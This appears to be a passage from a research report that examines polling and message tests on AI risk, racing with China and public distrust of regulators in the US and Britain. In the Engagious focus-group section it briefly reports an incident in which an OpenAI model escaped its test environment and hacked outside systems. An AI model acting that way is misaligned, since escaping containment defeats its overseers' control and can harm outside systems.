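Stone also asked people to explain AI to a friend, sorted the metaphors in 2,758 answers, and compared them with 465 metaphors from parliamentary debates, executives, civil servants, advocates and other elite sources. About 6% of the elite metaphors described a race, but almost none of the public's did. Diffusion calls the race metaphor "the defining frame of industry speakers" and advises campaigners to avoid it, because a sense of urgency and competition helps their opponents.

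Six per cent of 465 is only about 28 metaphors. The elites were also mostly discussing policy, while the survey respondents were saying what AI is. Someone explaining cars to a friend probably wouldn't mention the rivalry between Ford and Toyota. The result suggests that most people don't picture AI as a race, but they might still accept that companies are racing once someone makes the accusation.

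### Pace, pauses and superintelligence in American polls

Most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. In AP-NORC's September survey of 2,140 adults, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held this view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Fox News poll in January found that six in ten registered voters thought the same about the use of AI. Neither result shows whom people hold responsible. A teacher who can't keep up with students' use of chatbots could give the same answer as someone who believes OpenAI skips safety tests.

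Support for slowing down is also high. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, by Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, reports that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. Including that reason in the proposal probably raised support. The August survey sampled 1,000 adults online, but not at random.

Other pollsters do name the companies. In a late September survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. The survey also found that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published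 the firm's previous survey on the subject, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), but that doesn't show who paid for the new one.

In June, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until certain conditions were met, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68% supported and 25% opposed a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The bill would ban developers from creating superintelligent programs and halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

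| Survey | Subject | Who is named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | Nobody | 64% |
| Fox News | Use of AI is moving too fast | Nobody | About 60% |
| Just Capital | Pause or slow development to evaluate models | Nobody | 72% |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Oppose building superintelligent AI | Companies | 58% |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until conditions are met | Companies | 82% |
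| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Developers | 68% |

Questions that name companies have both the lowest and the highest results in the table, so they show no clear advantage. The proposals differ too much for a fair comparison. For example, it is easier to agree that companies should wait until a condition is met than to oppose superintelligence outright. None of these pollsters reports asking the same question with and without the word "companies".

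Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the speed of AI than about control over it. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted one. A message about racing may therefore do better with Republicans if it stresses that companies could lose control of AI, as well as how fast they are moving.

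### How much the China reply weakens support for caution

How people answer depends heavily on whether the pollster tells them that caution would make America lose its lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an attractive word, and voters could choose it without accepting that America would fall behind.

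Nine months later, the Politico Poll asked explicitly about the risk of falling behind, and the result was much closer. Although 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The two polls differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that campaigners should dispute the claim that safety means losing the lead.

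Some people who worry about competition from China still support pausing or slowing AI development. In the Just Capital survey, 33% of adults said more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, and 40% said the same about losing American technological or military dominance. Among people who use AI every day, 46% saw Chinese competition as a major problem, yet 78% supported a pause or slowdown, so at least 24% must have held both views. The AP-NORC survey found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half felt that way about competing with China.

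### Testing the racing charge

No published message test appears to isolate the claim that companies are racing recklessly, which makes it the least tested of the three charges. Demand Progress asked whether people trusted companies to give safety enough priority, but the question didn't mention competition. AI Impacts tested an argument about competition in general, which could apply even to well-meaning rivals. The British Long-term recording says that AI is "being developed without oversight or limits", but not who is developing it or why they are in a hurry.

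A small change to the invented news item about the hospital shutdown could fill this gap. One group would read that the company cut its safety testing short "to save money", a second that it did so "to release before an American rival", and a third "to release before a Chinese rival". Comparing the first two groups would show whether racing is a more persuasive charge than greed. Comparing the second and third would show whether people excuse a company that is trying to beat China.

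Half of each group should then read the reply that compulsory tests would give China the lead, before everyone says whether they support the tests. With 4,200 people per group, as in the original design, the six groups would need about 25,000 participants. The reply matters as much as the charge, because a racing message that gains five points of support but loses six once someone mentions China would leave a campaign worse off.

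## Rules for companies when people also distrust the regulator

Messages that blame AI companies usually call for the government to restrain them, but many people who hear these messages trust the government no more than they trust the companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26% must therefore have doubted both. People in that group could agree with the criticism of the companies and still see no point in the proposed law.

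### Competence, overreach and capture

People distrust regulators for different reasons. Some think officials lack the skill or speed to keep up with AI. Others fear that officials would use new powers too widely, perhaps against ordinary people or political opponents. A third worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee.

Addressing one worry about a regulator can make another worse. An agency that hires engineers from AI companies becomes more competent, but those engineers may see problems the way their former employers do. Making an agency independent of ministers protects it when companies lobby them, but gives voters less control if the agency goes too far.

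Suppose a law would give a regulator new powers over AI companies. A listener thinks there is a chance *p* that a company will cause harm of size *h*, and a chance *q* that the regulator would prevent it. The law also has drawbacks of size *c*, including the risk that officials misuse it. The listener should support the law if *pqh* is greater than *c*. Doubting the regulator's competence or suspecting that industry has captured it lowers *q*, while fearing overreach raises *c*.

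A company argument works by raising *p*, but if it says that the companies control politicians, it may also lower *q*. In an invented example, the argument raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.4. The product *pq* falls from 0.25 to 0.24, so the law looks slightly less worthwhile to the listener, even though they now think worse of the company. Technology arguments can also lower *q*, because a listener who hears that nobody can control advanced AI may conclude that a government agency can't either.

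No published message test appears to measure whether blaming companies lowers confidence in regulators. Diffusion cites a study by Bauhr and Grimes of more than 70 countries as evidence that exposing problems without offering a remedy makes people resigned and less politically engaged. That study wasn't about AI, but it is a reason to test messages that both blame companies and propose a remedy.

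### The Engagious dial groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, provides the most direct American evidence on this problem. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to react to messages about AI risk.

The main script began with problems people already worry about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moved on to emerging problems and then to possible catastrophes. Finally, it said that government had to act because frontier companies weren't taking safety seriously, and proposed six measures:

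- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

After hearing about the problems and risks, conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation. In both rounds they were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation", which Engagious attributes to mistrust of bureaucracy. That explanation is plausible, because a measure such as a kill switch has an obvious and limited purpose. "More regulation" leaves open who would get what power, so people who fear overreach can imagine the worst.

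The choice of measures probably helped too, because several of the six give little new power to federal officials. The kill switch puts a duty on companies, the proposal on state laws moves power away from Washington, and the one on data centres gives power to local people. Reactions to testing by the Department of Energy would best show how far conservatives' acceptance goes, since that measure depends most on a federal agency's judgement, but Engagious doesn't report reactions to each measure separately.

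Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some thought companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" So liberals mainly had doubts about *q*, while conservatives' mistrust of bureaucracy may have had more to do with *c*. A campaigner could answer the liberals by explaining who would check compliance and what the penalty would be, but the same details might worry a conservative who dislikes inspectors.

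In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The difference is hard to explain by distrust of the companies, which was higher among Democrats than Republicans in the Demand Progress poll, or by dislike of the speakers, since Navigator found that Republicans view Musk favourably. Liberals may have been more willing to believe the warning regardless of who gave it, or may have thought that executives would not speak against their own products without good reason.

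Quoting company leaders is awkward for a campaign that blames their companies, because the campaign is asking people to believe an executive's warnings about danger but doubt the same executive's assurances about safety. That position is consistent, since an admission can be more credible than a boast, but a short script has little room to explain why.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Engagious says this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. The British focus groups had dismissed similar warnings partly because the dangers seemed remote, so a real example may be a good answer to that objection.

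However, besides changing the example, Engagious acknowledged in the second script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have improved the response. The incident also supports both kinds of argument, because it shows what an AI system can do and that a company failed to contain its own system. A campaigner therefore can't tell from the result which argument to emphasise.

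Participants in the first round had supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident matters less for winning support for the measures than for raising concern about extreme risks. Engagious describes the incident's effect on concern but gives no figures for support before and after it.

The published summary also omits the number of participants, the dial scores and the client's name. If each of the four types of group met once per round with about ten people, about 80 people took part. A sample that small can show how people reason about a message, but not how many voters reason that way. Participants also hear one another, so one horrified person can affect everyone else's reaction.

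Engagious also tested an opposing script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about longer lives, abundant food and a stronger economy. The claims Engagious lists are all promises about AI. An opponent could instead concede that the companies need watching but argue that Washington would do it badly or use the rules to control what people can say. Engagious doesn't report testing that reply, which is the one most likely to appeal to people who distrust regulators.

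Some conservative men raised a different objection, that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Republicans overall may be less keen on international action. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries. But the men in the groups may have supported an agreement because it would bind China, and the Fox question did not present one that way.

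### British voters want laws from a government they distrust

In the *UK AI Compass*, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% held both views. Almost half (48%) said they had no trust at all, and 18% expressed some trust. Diffusion compares the 80% with a 2025 figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which put distrust of the government in general at 59%.

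People who trusted the government least were the keenest on laws. Only 3% of Alarmed Populists trusted it to control AI, compared with 41% of Market Optimists, the group least keen on stronger laws. This shows that people can demand a law without believing that the government is up to the job. A policy researcher in one focus group reasoned that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them. The comparison doesn't show that distrust makes people want regulation, because Alarmed Populists are also far more worried about AI, and answers about trust helped to define the groups.

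Diffusion attributes the distrust mainly to capture, saying people believe the government is competent enough to act but fear that the industry has too much influence over political leaders. The survey question doesn't support that distinction, since it asked about the government's *ability* to control AI, which sounds more like competence. Diffusion itself later says that people in low-trust areas see the state as "too captured, too inept, or too distant".

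Other evidence does show that many people worry about industry capturing the regulator. In an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults in September 2025, which Diffusion cites, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public interest. In the focus groups, a civil servant complained that people from frontier AI companies filled the government's advisory bodies. But a retiree doubted the government's competence, saying "I don't think that they can regulate anything," and wanted it to bring in experts. The obvious source of those experts is the same industry whose presence the civil servant objected to.

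Respondents opposed a national digital identity scheme by 51% to 35%, choosing a statement that it would give officials and companies too much power to track people. Yet 78% wanted the government to have the power to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Many people evidently accept government power over AI companies even though they object to power over themselves. Campaigners can use that difference by making clear that the law would apply to a few large developers and not to ordinary users.

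In the same survey, independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, the highest of any institution tested, while the AI Security Institute had −8. Diffusion concludes that campaigners should call the body they want an "independent watchdog" and avoid the institute's name.

That comparison is less informative than it looks because "independent regulators" is a category with an attractive adjective, while the AI Security Institute is a real organisation that most people don't know. As 54% had no opinion of the institute, its score implies that about 19% viewed it favourably and 27% unfavourably. Its obscurity explains why both figures are low, but not why more people viewed it unfavourably than favourably. Some may have been guessing from the name or expressing their opinion of the government. Since regulators with a record also have critics, a fairer test would compare the institute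 with a named British regulator, such as the one for water or broadcasting.

People liked the Independent Regulator recording, which proposed to strengthen the institute, despite the institute's poor rating. Even Alarmed Populists, who hardly trust the government on AI, rated the recording highly. This suggests that what a body can do matters more to people than their current opinion of it, although the survey didn't test the same recording with another body's name.

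Some focus group participants went further than the recording. A senior engineer called "audit" the wrong idea and proposed compulsory tests, public reports of incidents, and orders to withdraw a system after verified harm. The first two closely resemble measures Engagious tested in the United States. A withdrawal order also shows how the rule would work in practice, which might help with people who think regulators never do anything.

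### Does distrust decide where worried voters go?

Diffusion goes further, claiming that worry about AI is similar across Britain but leads voters to different parties depending on whether they trust the government to act. It describes distrust as a "switch": worried voters who trust the government move from Labour to the Greens, who promise tougher rules, while those who distrust it move to Reform. If this were right, an argument about companies that ends with a call for regulation would suit potential Green voters, but potential Reform voters would need a different one.

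Diffusion supports the claim with figures on distrust in four regions. The table adds the change in Green support from Diffusion's longer table of regional results, which omits the North East. Changes are in percentage points, from people's recalled 2024 vote to their intended vote.

| Region | No trust at all in government on AI | Change in Reform support | Change in Green support |
|---|---|---|---|
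| East Midlands | 64% | +11 | +11 |
| North East | 62% | +14 | Not given |
| Scotland | 51% | +21 | +3 |
| London | 34% | +7 | +12 |

Scotland fits the claim badly. Its distrust was close to the national figure of 48%, but it had the country's largest rise in Reform support and a tiny rise in Green support. Diffusion notes the mismatch in a table but doesn't explain it in the text.

The East Midlands is also a problem, because it had the most distrust of the four regions, yet Reform and the Greens gained equally there. Diffusion labels the East Midlands' 11-point rise for Reform "high" but the North East's 14-point rise "moderate". In the table of nine regions, only London and Wales had smaller rises for Reform than the East Midlands.

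Across the four regions, the correlation between distrust and the rise in Reform support is about 0.35, and all of it comes from London. Among the other three, Reform support rose less where distrust was higher, the opposite of what Diffusion predicts. London also differs from the rest of the country in other ways that could explain its politics, such as its residents' greater use of AI and excitement about it.

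Four regions would be too few to establish the claim even if they all fitted it. The regional samples are also small. If the survey reflected the population, only about 110 respondents lived in the North East, which gives the region's distrust figure a margin of error of at least nine points. The changes in party support depend on people's memories of how they voted 17 months earlier, and those memories were faulty. Only 14.7% recalled voting Conservative, although the party won 23.7% of the vote.

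Diffusion's attitude groups don't confirm the pattern, although Diffusion says they do. Alarmed Populists had the least trust in the government on AI, and slightly more of them intended to vote Green than Reform. Only 10% of Pragmatic Sceptics, the group that moved most strongly to the Greens, trusted the government on AI. Diffusion explains this by saying that they still believe the system can be fixed. That may be true, but the regional figures measure only trust in the current government, not belief that a government could be made to work.

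Party choice may also affect trust in the government. Someone who has decided to vote Reform has an obvious reason to say that a Labour government can't control AI. Diffusion could test its claim much better with data it already has. It could take people who left Labour and were equally worried about AI, and check whether those who trusted the government moved to different parties from those who didn't. Until then, campaigners have little reason to stop asking Reform voters to support regulation, since the attitude group most inclined to vote Reform overwhelmingly chose strong laws.

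### American distrust changes with the president

In the United States, distrust of the government on AI depends on who is in power. The table uses Pew Research Center data to show the share of people with little or no confidence in each institution. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
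| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the government. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans. A smaller party gap had also opened in doubt about companies, although overall doubt about them hadn't changed.

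In an earlier survey, from 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not. Republicans were also more trusting here, at 54% compared with 36% of Democrats. The question was about the country and not specifically its government, so these figures can't be combined with those in the table to show a trend.

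Democrats have lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, but most think it has regulated too little. In a survey from February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 72% of independents and a smaller majority of Republicans. Someone who doubts that the government will regulate "effectively" may expect officials to do nothing because they are too close to the companies, or may expect them to do too much. A campaigner who reads both answers as hostility to regulation will misjudge the audience. A message test from 2024 may also be a poor guide to which party needs reassurance now.

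Fear of big government persists on the right. In Fox News's June poll, more voters called Big Tech the greater threat than big government, but Republicans and independents were evenly split. Big government led by 11 points among very conservative voters and by eight among mothers. Chris Anderson, the Democrat on the bipartisan team that runs the poll, said concerns about overreach were moving towards technology companies. Trump was president both in 2019, when most voters chose big government, and in 2026, so a change of president can't explain the shift.

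To very conservative voters, a message that blames AI companies and proposes a large new agency may seem to strengthen a bigger threat to protect them from a smaller one. But the question didn't ask about AI rules, and people can fear government in general and still want it to do a particular job. In the May Fox News poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats prioritised protecting the public interest on AI.

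### Who should write the rules and who should enforce them

Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,690 American adults about particular rules in June 2026 and published the results in July as *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Of those surveyed, 43% said the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% didn't have enough information to say.

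The option that 43% chose said that the companies shape rules to favour established firms, which introduced the idea of regulatory capture to people who may not have thought of it. But the option that 9% chose also gave an explanation, that the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm, so the question was reasonably balanced. When campaigners say that even the AI companies want regulation, some listeners will take that as a reason to distrust the regulation.

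People were much less suspicious of the government when asked about a specific power. Eighty percent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, with almost no difference between the parties. If Pew's figure on confidence in the government still held in June, at least 47% of Americans both doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively and wanted it to have this power.

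Support was lower on a more general question about who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. 49% said the government, 16% said the companies, and 35% weren't sure. Part of the gap comes from the wording. In the blocking question, someone had already found the system risky, so respondents only had to decide what should happen next. In the general question, they had to decide whose judgement to trust, and they could say they weren't sure. Conservatives in the Engagious groups showed a similar pattern, preferring a defined power to a broad grant of authority.

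Measures that rely less on officials drew even more support. Verasight found that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Outsiders can check published results, which makes it harder for either the company or a captured regulator to hide a problem. But the question mentioned no costs or delays, and nearly everyone likes openness in principle.

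Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe, by 30% to 14%. The poll was taken during a public dispute between the two over a new model. The article doesn't mention the other 56%, who said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans chose the government by 38% to 9%, which may reflect their view of the Trump administration as much as their view of regulators.

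The same survey included a small experiment on who proposes a measure. Respondents read about a plan to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and a random half were told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it was 59% and 48%. If about 550 Republicans took part, the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points, so his name probably put some of them off.

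The plan takes far more from the companies than a safety test does, yet most Republicans accepted it when they didn't know whose idea it was. Some of what looks like fear of overreach may be distrust of the politician asking for the power. However, the plan gives the public a share of the profits, which is easier to like than new rules, and it doesn't depend on competent regulators.

Voters also want more than one level of government involved. In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from acting. Letting states act until Congress does is close to one of the Engagious measures. It may reassure people who expect companies to capture the federal government, because a company would have to win over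 many legislatures instead of one.

None of these measures directly addresses people's feeling of powerlessness over AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May that 78% of respondents said they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. The question asked about companies and government together, so the result doesn't show whether people felt ignored by one or both.

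### What trust predicts in seven countries

Two studies have estimated how trust relates to support for regulation, and they disagree. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used an American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. On this evidence, a message that blames AI companies needs to lower trust in them without also lowering trust in the government.

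The newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how that rating varied with each of the respondents' other attitudes, holding the rest constant.

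People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust, but the margin of error was about 0.15, so there may be no relationship. Those with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher, also within the margin of error. In a second analysis, which counted only whether people agreed that AI needs regulation, those with high trust in the firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing. This relationship is small, but in the opposite direction to the one Bullock and colleagues found.

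The studies asked about different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Slowing or banning AI would cost the companies a great deal, so people who trust them have a reason to object. But "AI requires regulation" could refer to almost any rules, including ones the companies would welcome. The older study's American data also date from Biden's presidency, when Democrats were more confident about regulation than Republicans, whereas Republicans are now the more confident party.

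The newer result doesn't show that arguments about the companies fail. It found that people who distrust AI companies don't support regulation more than other people who see AI as equally risky. But suppose a message convinces someone that the companies are reckless, and this makes AI seem more dangerous to them, so they support regulation. That change would count in this analysis entirely as an effect of perceived risk. The analysis also compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when a message changes someone's mind.

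The large role of perceived risk doesn't clearly favor arguments about the technology either. Respondents were asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and a person could have called it a risk because of the firms that build it.

Trust mattered more when respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI. Those with high trust in government preferred government-written rules more strongly than those with low trust did. People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government-written rules, but still slightly preferred them to rules written by the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons in advance and describe them as exploratory. They had predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but found only modest differences.

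The purpose of the rules also mattered much more to respondents than who writes them. Respondents chose proposals meant to protect people's safety about 12 points more often than those meant to promote innovation, while the gap between government and technology firms was only about three points. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and firms. Campaigners addressing people who distrust the government might therefore do better to focus more on what a rule would protect people from than on the agency in charge.

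Respondents who distrusted both the government and the companies had no good option. The study didn't include an independent regulator, outside inspectors or a right to sue, the alternatives most likely to appeal to someone who believes the companies are dangerous and the government works for them.
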